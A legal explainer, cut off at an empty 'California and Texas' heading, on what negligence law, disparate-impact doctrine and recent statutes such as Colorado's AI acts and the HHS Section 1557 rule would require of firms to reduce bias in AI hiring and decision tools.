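# What would count as reasonable care in reducing bias in deployed AI models

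## What do bias, negligence and reasonable care mean?

Companies and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) models to help decide whom to hire, whom to lend to, what to charge for insurance and whom to investigate for fraud. For legal purposes, such a model is biased when it treats or affects groups of people differently without adequate justification. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026) warned that hiring tools can shut out qualified workers on the basis of race, sex, ethnicity or disability because the data behind the tools do not reflect all workers. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against discrimination at work.

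Two bodies of American law are relevant to firms responsible for biased AI models. Antidiscrimination statutes forbid certain kinds of unequal treatment. Negligence law, which judges developed case by case, makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Reasonable care is the care that a reasonable person or firm would take in the same circumstances to avoid foreseeable harm. No court has yet set a general standard of care for AI bias, so one has to infer from settled doctrine what reasonable care would require of a developer (the firm that builds or substantially modifies a model) or a deployer (the firm that uses it to make or inform decisions).

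### Negligence

A negligence claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and injury, according to CALI's open textbook *Introduction to Negligence*. The legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024) discusses these elements in relation to AI firms in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. Duty is usually easy to prove, because modern courts define it broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Breach is a failure to take reasonable care. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable. Injury means actual harm, so a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but owes no one compensation. The standard injuries are bodily harm and property damage, and a lost job interview does not fit easily into this element.

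Most of the argument about AI bias concerns breach. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, names three primary factors in a passage that Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces: how likely harm foreseeably was, how severe it foreseeably would be, and how burdensome the precautions against it were. (The Hand formula, a cost-benefit test, turns these factors into an inequality.)

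The standard is objective. Choi explains that courts hold a newly licensed teenager to the same standard of driving as a professional racer, and would expect every AI modeler, from unpaid hobbyist to paid expert, to know what a reasonably prudent modeler knows. Ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse, so if comparing outcomes between groups is a common check, a firm that skipped it would fall short of the standard even if nobody on the team had thought of it. But modelers would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners have not yet absorbed.

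Good motives do not excuse negligence either. Under a Wisconsin jury instruction in CALI's *Negligence*, a person who creates an unreasonable risk "without intending to do harm" is negligent. Intent is a different and more serious kind of fault. A person intends a result by acting to bring it about, or by acting while knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. Strict liability does not require fault. For example, a firm's screening software might turn away qualified women. If managers set it up to do that, they intended the harm. If nobody wanted the result but a reasonable firm would have tested the software and found the problem, the firm was negligent. Under strict liability, the firm would pay even if it had tested the software as carefully as possible.

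### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law makes different distinctions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Claimants can bring claims under two theories, disparate treatment and disparate impact, which the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) compares.

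Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Páez (2021), in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, points out that the doctrine also covers employers who classify people by a protected trait even if prejudice isn't their reason. A hiring model that takes sex as an input may therefore raise a disparate treatment issue even if its designers meant well.

Disparate impact doctrine covers neutral practices that burden a protected group more than others and lack adequate justification. It dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was closely related to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

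A disparate-impact case has three steps, which the Congressional Research Service illustrates with an employer who hires only stockroom workers at least six feet tall. First, applicants must identify the specific practice and show that it causes a substantial disparity. The height rule excludes more women than men. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity, perhaps because workers have to reach the top shelves. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative, perhaps step stools, would meet the same need. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), lists the same steps but interprets them far more favorably to employers.

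Claimants lose most of these cases. They won about 19% of the time in the federal courts of appeals and 25% in the district courts, according to a count of decisions from the early 1980s to 2002 that Páez cites.

Páez also likens disparate treatment to an intentional tort and disparate impact to strict liability, since a claimant can prove disparate impact without showing that anyone meant harm or was careless. The comparison is loose, because an employer can defeat a disparate impact claim with a good enough business reason, while no reason, however good, would excuse a strictly liable defendant. The test for a less discriminatory alternative looks much like a test of care, since it depends on whether the employer could have done something else. But the point of a negligence suit is compensation, and a claimant who proves disparate impact under Title VII cannot collect the kind of damages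 available for disparate treatment.

### A running example

In this invented example, an employer uses a model to screen résumés. Each year the model advances 30% of applicants from the reference group, which is the group with the highest selection rate. It advances 21% of the 20,000 applicants from a protected group, or 4,200 people. The difference between the two rates, called the selection-rate gap, is nine percentage points. At the reference group's rate, the model would advance 6,000 people from the protected group each year, 1,800 more than it does.

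American employers usually compare such rates by dividing the lower by the higher. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact is the Guidelines' term for a disparity that calls for justification. In the example, 21 / 30 = 0.70, which is below 0.80, so the screener fails. It would pass if it selected 24% of the protected group, which would mean advancing 600 more people. The gap would still be six percentage points, or 1,200 people.

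The four-fifths rule is a screening guide and does not define what is illegal. The EEOC and its fellow agencies, in *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), called it a "rule of thumb" for directing enforcers' attention to serious discrepancies. An employer who fails it may still justify the practice, and one who passes may still be discriminating. Two examples from the EEOC's questions and answers show it giving the wrong signal:

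- An employer picks three of 20 male applicants and one of 10 female applicants. The ratio of the rates is 0.67, but four selections are too few to prove anything.
- An employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to lose out. With numbers large enough to rule out chance, the agencies would treat this as adverse impact.

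AI screeners tend to resemble the arrest-record case because they process so many people. If the reference group in the running example also numbered 20,000, even a difference between 30% and 29% would be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The Guidelines count a gap that passes the four-fifths test only if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", so at this scale whether such a gap counts depends almost entirely on its practical significance.

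The agencies also look first at the whole selection process, including interviews, and usually leave its components alone if the overall result shows no adverse impact. This enforcement policy does not guarantee employers protection from private suits.

### Why the measures conflict

Selection rates don't take into account which applicants were suitable. Two other kinds of measure, error rates and calibration, try to do so. Error rates are the share of suitable applicants whom the screener rejects and the share of unsuitable applicants whom it advances. A model is calibrated if, among applicants with the same score, the same share turns out to be suitable in every group.

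All of these depend on the base rate, the share of each group that could do the job. The table fills in the running example under two assumptions about the protected group. In both, 70% of the people the screener advances from each group are suitable, so "advance" means the same thing for everyone (a partial form of calibration).

| Per 1,000 applicants | Reference group, 300 suitable | Protected group, if 210 are suitable | Protected group, if 300 are suitable |
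|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 300 | 210 | 210 |
| Advanced and suitable | 210 | 147 | 147 |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| Unsuitable applicants advanced | 12.9% | 8.0% | 9.0% |

If base rates are equal, as in the last column, the screener rejects half of the protected group's suitable applicants and under a third of the reference group's, which is a serious failure. If base rates differ, as in the middle column, the screener can produce the same 21% while treating suitable applicants from both groups equally, though unsuitable applicants are now more likely to pass if they belong to the reference group.

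Now suppose the employer in the middle column wants to close the selection-rate gap by advancing 300 people from each group, while keeping the suitable share at 70%. Seventy percent of 300 is 210, which is every suitable applicant that the protected group has. The screener would have to find all of them while continuing to miss 30% of the suitable applicants in the reference group. Closing one gap opens another. The arithmetic behind this is general:

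selection rate = base rate × share of suitable applicants advanced ÷ share of advanced applicants who are suitable

If the last two quantities are the same for both groups but the base rates differ, the selection rates must differ too. A screener that made no errors would still advance 30% of one group and 21% of the other. Páez cites a 2017 proof by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan that three notions of fairness cannot all hold at once except in rare special cases.

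Different measures of bias can also give different results in real systems. Páez describes a study of the résumé search engines run by Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, covering more than 855,000 candidates. Men and women as groups received significantly different distributions of ranks, but the gender gap was small when the researchers compared candidates with similar features.

This makes negligence harder to apply. Choi observes that reasonableness works well as a standard where a community shares norms, and less well where opinion is deeply divided. A jury considering a biased screener would first have to decide which gap a reasonable firm would have measured, and then whether the firm had done enough about it.

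### Where bias comes from

The calculation above also assumed a trustworthy base rate, which employers rarely have. An employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed, and it knows how the people it hired performed mainly through their managers' ratings. Those ratings often serve as the labels, the "right answers" from which a model learns. If managers rated one group too harshly, the model will learn to do the same, and checking its calibration against those ratings won't reveal the problem.

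The rest of the training data can mislead in a similar way. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce. Páez recounts that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" or the names of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected this, but could not be sure the tool wouldn't sort candidates unfairly in other ways, and scrapped the project. The college names were proxies, apparently neutral information that stands in for a protected trait. Deleting the sex field from an application does little good while proxies remain, and a long résumé may contain a great many.

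Bias can also come from how a model is used. Moving the cut-off score changes both groups' selection rates, and usually the ratio between them, even if the model stays the same. Under the Uniform Guidelines, evidence strong enough to support a pass/fail test may be too weak to support ranking people by their scores. A measurement can also work for some people but not others. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, which scored video interviews and by its own account based 29% of a candidate's score on facial movements. The group argued that tracking eye movements could penalize autistic candidates, who tend to look at a speaker's mouth. HireVue dropped facial analysis in early 2021.

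Most of these cases involve scoring models, which a developer trains on past examples to predict one thing, such as how well a candidate will perform. The model outputs a number, the employer picks the cut-off, and someone holds the training data and labels, which an expert could examine. A general-purpose language model is instead trained to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and its developer then adjusts it to follow instructions. An employer can use it to screen résumés by describing the job and asking it to assess each candidate, so there may be no labels about job performance to examine. Associations between groups and occupations can come from the training text or the later adjustment, and the employer's wording can add more.

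Disparate impact analysis covers generative AI that sorts people just as it covers a written exam, but generative AI is much harder to test. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, note that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, so free text and video are far harder to cover than a short form. They imagine a claimant who faces a screener built from large language and video models and finds that methods for mapping the possible alternatives work on tidy categories but break down on unstructured material. Knowledge is also more scattered than with a scoring model, because the employer that writes the instructions has usually never seen the training data, and the developer may not know that anyone is using the model to read résumés.

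## Can a person treated unfairly by an AI system sue in negligence?

The screener in the running example rejects 15,800 protected-group applicants each year. Suppose one of them sues the firm that built the screener. Proof that the firm never compared selection rates would bear on whether it breached a duty of care, but a judge might dismiss the case before reaching that question. The developer has three arguments for dismissal: the applicant is a stranger to it, has no physical injury, and could sue someone under a civil rights statute that Congress wrote for such cases.

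Claimants are nevertheless suing in negligence over AI harms. According to Och in *Negligence & AI*, they do so because no comprehensive federal statute lets them sue over such harms, and because negligence is a flexible claim that they can plead in virtually any court.

### Duty to a stranger

Duty is usually easy to establish, but if a court finds none, the claim fails however careless the defendant was. Choi suggests that some courts might find no duty when a developer offers a model free to the public and it injures a distant person whom nobody could have foreseen at release. That argument is weak for a résumé screener, because the developer built it to score applicants. It is stronger when an employer uses a general-purpose language model to screen résumés without telling the developer.

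The developer can also point out that the employer rejected the applicant. People generally owe no duty to prevent harm by third parties, though Choi notes exceptions, including one for defendants who actively increased the danger. Selling employers a score that underrates one group arguably does that.

Och, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, lists duties that claimants may allege, such as using representative data, testing for the particular use, warning of known limitations and training the customer's staff. Courts will decide whether any of these duties exists by looking at the relationship between the parties, the defendant's degree of control and the context. Those factors make the employer easier to sue than the developer. The employer invited the application, chose the cut-off and sent the rejection, while the developer may never have learned the applicant's name.

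### Economic and emotional loss

Injury is the harder element to prove. A pedestrian hit by a car can recover lost wages because they result from a physical injury. Someone who loses only wages has suffered pure economic loss, and courts often dismiss negligence claims for it. According to Choi, they do so because these losses are hard to quantify and could expose defendants to unlimited liability, and because the parties could have allocated the risk in a contract.

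The reasons apply unevenly to a rejected applicant. The loss is hard to calculate, since the applicant lost a chance of an interview, which might have led to a job, which might have paid more than whatever the applicant found instead. Unlimited liability is less of a concern, because the employer's records list all 20,000 applicants, and a minority of courts allow recovery when they can limit the loss in some identifiable way. The contract argument barely applies, because the developer made its contract with the employer and the applicant had no say in it.

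Courts also often refuse to compensate emotional distress unless it comes with a physical impact or physical symptoms, although they have relaxed this requirement somewhat. Choi reports that some scholars think the law's preference for physical injury reflects a historical bias toward the kinds of claims that men bring.

Courts have recognized intangible harm before, most notably in data breach cases. In September 2025, a federal judge in Virginia let a negligence claim proceed against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that runs the national transplant waiting list, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kidney Donor Advances Data Breach Suit Against Organ Network* (2025). A kidney donor alleged that UNOS had left donors' and recipients' personal information open to unauthorized users for 16 years. A rejected job applicant could argue that a lost job is at least as concrete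 an injury as an exposed record. But several federal statutes already let people sue for discrimination, and the developer's lawyers would argue that donors had no comparable statute for careless record-keeping.

### Statutes that displace negligence

When a legislature creates a remedy for a particular wrong, courts sometimes treat it as the only one. In *Waffle House v. Williams* (2010), the Texas Supreme Court held that the state's civil rights statute displaced a negligent supervision claim based on the same sexual harassment. The HR Specialist's *Negligence can't stand in for discrimination in N.Y* (2014), a newsletter item for employers, said that claimants in New York could no longer add negligent hiring, supervision and retention claims to ordinary discrimination cases. Both examples concern careless management of people, though courts could extend the reasoning to careless testing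 of software.

An employer sued in negligence over an AI hiring system can argue that civil rights statutes displace the claim. Title VII covers only employers with at least 15 employees and offers no compensatory damages for disparate impact, and an applicant who could bring the same complaint as negligence would escape both limits. But Title VII expressly preserves liability under state law, so the employer's argument has to rest mainly on the state's own civil rights statute, and the answer will vary by state.

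A developer that denies being covered by Title VII can't easily claim that Title VII is the applicant's exclusive remedy against it. A court has let a suit against the software vendor Workday proceed on the theory that it acts as employers' agent, HR Dive reports. If Title VII does cover developers, they have a stronger argument that it displaces negligence claims, but applicants also have less need to sue in negligence.

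Online platforms may also have a defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's content. Choi reports substantial doubt that Section 230 protects AI outputs, because the system itself generates them.

### The nearest cases

No court is known to have allowed or dismissed a negligence claim over a biased algorithm. The closest negligence suits concern mistakes by facial recognition systems. Ousmane Bah accused Apple and a security firm of negligently linking his face to a thief's, which led to multiple theft charges. MLex's *Plaintiff drops US claims against Apple over in-store facial recognition* (2021) reports that his lawyers agreed to dismiss the claims in December 2021. Harvey Murphy sued Macy's and Sunglass Hut's parent company for negligence and false imprisonment after police arrested him for a robbery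 at a Texas Sunglass Hut, according to Bend Bulletin's *Macy's faces lawsuit for alleged false arrest due to facial recognition tech* (2024). As reported, both complaints are about a wrong match, and neither depends on the system doing worse with one racial group. A wrongful arrest is also a more familiar injury than a lost job interview.

Two suits over kidney transplants involve much clearer group bias. Hospitals used to estimate patients' kidney function with a formula that multiplied the result by 1.21 if the patient was Black. The multiplier made Black patients look healthier, and they waited longer because patients could start accruing time on the waiting list only once their score fell to 20. In *Dexter Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (UNOS), Welch's 2011 test gave a score of 23 with the multiplier and 19 without it. After UNOS changed its policy, it credited him with 2,417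 more days of waiting time, about 6.6 years. By then he was too ill to receive a kidney.

These look like good facts for a negligence claim. A medical journal had published doubts about the multiplier in 2011, UNOS did not prohibit it until July 2022, and a delayed transplant is a physical harm. But Welch sued for breach of fiduciary duty and under civil rights statutes, chiefly Title VI, which forbids race discrimination in federally funded programs and allows damages only for intentional discrimination. Before trial, the judge ended the Title VI claim against UNOS and the fiduciary claim against the hospital, but not the Title VI claim against the hospital. In *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center*, a 2024 decision on the same formula, a California court dismissed the fiduciary claim against UNOS and found it plausible that the hospital owed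 its patient such a duty. This pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping to sue a developer, which, like UNOS, usually affects people through another organization's decisions.

Negligence may have been left out because courts judge doctors by the customary practice of their profession, and Welch's hospital argued that it had only applied an accepted medical standard. The multiplier was a single number in a published formula. A claimant challenging a trained model would rarely have anything so easy to identify.

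### Negligence inside discrimination law

Several scholars think discrimination law already contains a standard of care. In *Negligent Discrimination*, Oppenheimer (1993) read Title VII as imposing a duty of care on employers when they hire, keep and dismiss employees. In a passage that Páez quotes, Oppenheimer reasons that an employer who could have used a less discriminatory alternative has "breached its duty of care", because it could have protected people better without sacrificing any legitimate business interest. Liability then depends on what the employer knew or should have known about the effects of its practice, and on whether it could have prevented them.

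Suppose a second screener, equally accurate and at the same cost, would have advanced 25% of the protected group in the running example, or 800 more people a year. An employer who knew this and kept the first screener already risks losing at the third step of a disparate-impact case. Oppenheimer's theory matters more for an employer who never looked for an alternative. Title VII refers to an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, and it is hard to refuse something without knowing that it exists. Under a negligence standard, a court would consider whether a reasonable employer would have looked for one.

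In *Bias in the Air*, Ford (2014) proposed something similar, a limited duty of care to make employment decisions for good cause. In a *Yale Law Journal* essay, Ford wrote that much of antidiscrimination law already implies that employers have a duty to avoid decisions that cause inequality, but that this duty is "at war" with the parts of the law that treat freedom from discrimination as an individual entitlement.

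Title VII has rough counterparts to intentional torts and strict liability but none to negligence, so a 2021 proposal would add a separate claim called negligent disparate impact. The new claim would have its own versions of the business necessity defense and the less discriminatory alternative. A claimant who won could collect compensatory damages, so a careless employer would pay more than a blameless one but less than one who discriminated on purpose. The claim is meant to encourage more victims to sue and employers to eliminate discriminatory practices sooner.

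Páez describes a doctrine of "discrimination per se" proposed by the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa. It is modeled on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as unreasonable conduct without further argument. If an employer failed to audit its automated hiring system for disparate impact and correct what it found, that failure would be prima facie evidence of intent to discriminate, and the employer would have to prove that its practice was not discriminatory. An applicant could therefore use evidence of carelessness to establish intent, the most serious kind of fault. Ajunwa would base the doctrine on a statutory duty to audit. Without that duty, the employer has broken no statute, and the comparison with negligence per se is much weaker. Páez objects for a different reason, which is that the doctrine goes against a trend away from strict liability and toward reasonable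 care.

The text of Title VII is an objection to all of this. It names disparate treatment and disparate impact, and Congress did not add negligence when it wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. Under the 2021 proposal, the existing wording already contains the elements of duty, causation and injury, but a judge could fairly reply that Congress chose which violations would carry damages. *Intent and Liability in Employment Discrimination* proposes amending the statute to tie an employer's liability to its level of intent, which seems the more realistic way to get damages for careless discrimination.

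### The harassment standard

Courts already apply a negligence standard under Title VII in harassment cases, which is the best reply to the textual objection. An employer is liable for harassment by a co-worker if it knew or should have known about it and failed to take prompt and appropriate action, or if it gave employees no reasonable way to complain. The *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (February 2026) cites the Supreme Court's 1998 statement that negligence sets "a minimum standard for employer liability under Title VII". The agency was supporting a robotics lab manager who says that a student harassed her at the University of Pennsylvania, and it asked the court to apply the same standard to harassment by outsiders. The Penn State Dickinson Law Civil Rights Appellate Clinic (2026) urged the court to do the same.

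Under the EEOC's compliance manual (2006), it points to negligence if an employer didn't monitor the workplace, ignored complaints, had no system for registering them, or discouraged people from making them. The list would apply easily to an employer that uses a résumé screener. That employer would be expected to track selection rates, let applicants challenge a result, and act when a gap appeared between groups.

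A 2005 Seventh Circuit case that the EEOC quotes offers a precedent of sorts for liability without a human wrongdoer. The court imagined a hospital patient who keeps a macaw that bites women but not men. If the hospital did nothing, it would be responsible for exposing its female employees to the bird, even though a macaw is not an employee and does not respond to reasoning or sanctions. An AI screener is largely similar in these respects. The EEOC also relies on an old rule of agency law that makes an employer liable for negligently permitting wrongs committed "with instrumentalities under his control", although the rule concerns wrongs by persons.

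The analogy to harassment cases is limited. In those cases, negligence determines whether the employer is liable for what someone else did, but the employee still has to prove harassment because of sex. The employer's carelessness does not make the underlying conduct discriminatory. The macaw and a screener that marks down the word "women's" both fit this requirement because they treat women differently from men. A screener that prefers unbroken work histories, and so rejects more women, is harder to fit because it raises the usual disparate-impact problem, which the harassment cases do not resolve.

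The negligence standard is also unsettled in harassment law itself. In *Bivens v. Zep*, the manager of a client motel locked a visiting sales representative in an office and asked her for a date, according to HR Dive. The Sixth Circuit held in August 2025 that her employer would be liable only if it had desired the harassment or been substantially certain that it would happen. The EEOC says the Third Circuit and at least nine others use a negligence standard, but the Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026. The intent test therefore remains in force in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, according to National Law Review's *A Tale of Two Standards* (2026).

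The EEOC objects that this test gives employers less reason to set up complaint systems or investigate complaints. The objection would be even stronger for AI bias, because an employer that never calculates selection rates can hardly be substantially certain that its screener disadvantages anyone. Such a test would therefore give employers a reason not to check.

### The price of a fault requirement

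Reading negligence into disparate impact could also make claims harder to win. At present an applicant can win without showing that the employer knew or should have known about the gap. If judges treated disparate impact as a form of negligence, the applicant might also have to prove that a reasonable employer would have foreseen the gap and prevented it. An employer whose tests before launch showed no gap would then have a good defense, even if the screener did not predict job performance.

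Páez acknowledges that some scholars see the borrowing of tort concepts as an attempt to restrict discrimination law by tightening its rules on causation. The 2021 proposal avoids this problem in principle, since it would add a negligence claim and leave ordinary disparate impact law unchanged. But judges might not keep the two separate, particularly while the Justice Department is urging narrow readings of disparate impact. Although claimants already seldom win disparate impact cases, an injunction against a biased screener can help thousands of later applicants. The prospect of damages that courts may never award doesn't justify making such injunctions harder to get.

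### Care without a negligence claim

A firm's care can affect its liability even if no applicant sues in negligence. In an ordinary disparate-impact case, the employer's validation studies and its search for alternatives are the natural evidence at the second and third steps. Lenders face similar claims. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit revived a class action accusing Navy Federal Credit Union of racial discrimination in mortgage lending, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal's mortgage lending practices* (2026). A lender that has tested its underwriting and kept the results will have more evidence to offer in such a case.

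Ignoring a known problem can also be worse than negligence. The judge in Welch's case noted that an organization can be liable under Title VI for deliberate indifference to known discrimination. At the pleading stage, the judge counted the published criticism of the kidney formula in Welch's favor. A firm that finds a large gap and carries on gives a future claimant a similar argument, at least where the model treats people differently by race.

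Consumer protection law also applies to how developers advertise their AI systems. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission prohibited the developer IntelliVision from misrepresenting its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias (Maatman and Donoho, *The FTC Issues Three New Orders Showing Its Increased 2024 Enforcement Activities*). A developer who wants to make such a claim is safer testing the software first. Och warns that a company's internal policies and public commitments can be used as evidence of the care it should have taken, and advises firms to adopt policies they will actually carry out. Some lawmakers have written duties of care for AI into statutes rather than wait for the common law to develop them.

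## What have lawmakers, regulators and courts required so far?

Colorado came closest to writing the negligence standard into an AI statute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a statute that contains no duty of care. The original is still one of the most detailed official accounts of what reasonable care would involve.

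### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

SB 24-205 covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact based on a protected trait, so a firm would have had to look to other discrimination law to know which gaps counted. The nine-point gap in the running example would have counted only if the employer had no adequate justification for it.

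A developer owed care only for risks from the intended and contracted uses of its system. It had to summarize the training data for deployers, tell them the system's known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, and explain how it had evaluated the system for discrimination and how they should monitor it. If the developer learned that a deployed system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

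A deployer had to:

- run a risk management program and update it regularly;
- complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- check each year that the system was not causing discrimination;
- tell people about the system before it affected a decision, and after an adverse decision give them the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible;
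- notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the system had caused discrimination.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the program and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data, but they still owed the duty of care. For everyone else, the program had to be reasonable given recognized technical standards, the deployer's size and complexity, the systems it used and the data it processed. Negligence law's objective standard makes fewer allowances of this kind.

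A firm that followed the statute's requirements gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. If the employer in the running example had assessed its screener every year, recorded the gap, described its efforts to reduce it and sent the required notices, a court would have presumed that the employer had used reasonable care even though the gap was still nine points. The attorney general could have rebutted the presumption, perhaps with evidence that the employer had turned down a cheap and effective fix.

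The drafting was slightly circular, because the presumption applied to a firm that "complied with this section", and the section began with the duty of reasonable care itself. The sensible reading is that the firm had to complete the listed steps. One of those steps, an impact assessment, had to include any metrics the deployer used to evaluate performance, but the statute did not specify a measure of bias, set a maximum gap between groups or require a search for less discriminatory alternatives.

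The Colorado General Assembly also gave firms a defense if they discovered and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, provided they otherwise complied with a recognized risk management framework. Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued. Rejected applicants could not sue under the statute or use it as the basis for a private suit over violations of any other law, which would have made negligence per se hard to argue. They kept any common law claims they already had, and employers could not have relied on the presumption in those cases.

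### The replacement

Colorado's legislature had postponed the AI law's start date from February to June 30, 2026. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in a lawsuit brought by the AI company xAI, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attorney general had confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14.

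The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mainly requires firms to disclose information. It does not impose a duty of reasonable care or require impact assessments or risk management programs. Developers must describe a system's intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and how to monitor it. Deployers must give notice that they use the system. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, they must explain the system's role and tell people how to correct inaccurate data and request human review.

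The old law required developers to disclose limitations that were "known or reasonably foreseeable", but the new one requires them to disclose only known limitations. This change matters a great deal for negligence, because a developer that never compares selection rates across groups doesn't know of any gap and so has none to disclose. A foreseeability standard would let a regulator ask whether the developer should have looked.

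The new right to human review is fairly demanding where it applies. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. But the deployer only has to offer review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and reviewing individual cases is a poor way to detect group bias. Someone who rereads one rejected résumé may notice that the screener overlooked relevant experience, but won't see a gap between groups unless somebody adds up the results by group.

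The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. In May, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) cautioned that xAI's lawsuit might delay it, but on November 20 *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the date. The attorney general must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the state's law department in the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

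Early enforcement will probably be light as well. The attorney general's office published draft rules in October and said in an accompanying letter that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that this policy was not binding and left the phrase undefined. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. It also pointed out that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, which is a fair criticism of any rule meant to define reasonable precautions.

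Complying with SB 26-189 is no defense to a claim under any other law. The act leaves discrimination suits in place and divides fault between developers and deployers, but it doesn't define careful conduct for either. In a negligence case, an applicant's lawyer could still cite the repealed list of precautions to show that lawmakers once thought them feasible. The defense would answer that the same legislature dropped them before anyone had to comply, and a judge might well exclude the list.

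### Reasonable efforts in health care

A federal health regulation now in force contains something close to a duty of care. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) implemented it in a 2024 rule that includes a provision on "patient care decision support tools", from flowcharts to AI models. Under the text in CustomsMobile's *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each such tool, they must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination. Both duties began on May 1, 2025.

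The regulation does not define reasonable efforts. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to health care organizations, suggests what they may include. To identify risks, a hospital could read the medical literature, consult registries of AI tools and ask vendors which variables their products use. To reduce risks, it could write policies for using the tools, train staff, let staff override a tool's output, investigate complaints and audit the tools' performance in practice.

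The letter also lists what the agency may consider when it judges a hospital's efforts to identify risks:

- the hospital's size and resources, so that one with an IT department and a health equity officer would have to do more than a small practice;
- what information was available when it used the tool;
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended or customized it;
- whether the developer had told it about possible discrimination or about the tool's inputs;
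- whether it had a process for evaluating tools at all.

These factors resemble the ones a jury would weigh in a negligence case. The available information affects whether harm was foreseeable, and resources affect how much of a burden precautions would be. The agency also expects more care with some traits than with others, and race as an input calls for greater scrutiny than age, which more often has a clinical justification.

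One of the letter's examples is the kidney formula at issue in Welch's lawsuit. Because the formula's problems were public, a hospital that used it had to address them. Switching to the version without a race adjustment would be enough. A hospital that kept the old formula would have to make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as Black did not receive fewer referrals or transplant listings as a result.

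However, the regulation's duties to identify and mitigate apply only to tools that use a protected trait as an input, which leaves a large gap. An AI model that relies on proxies such as postal codes is subject to the general ban on discrimination, but apparently not to these two duties. The HHS Office for Civil Rights makes this limit less clear by using pulse oximeters as another example. These devices can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, though nobody enters the patient's race. The rule also binds only the organizations that use the tools, not the developers, although customers may ask developers more questions as a result.

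In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated parts of the 2024 rule concerning gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the one on decision tools. HHS confirmed in the notice that the rest of the rule remains in force.

### California and Texas

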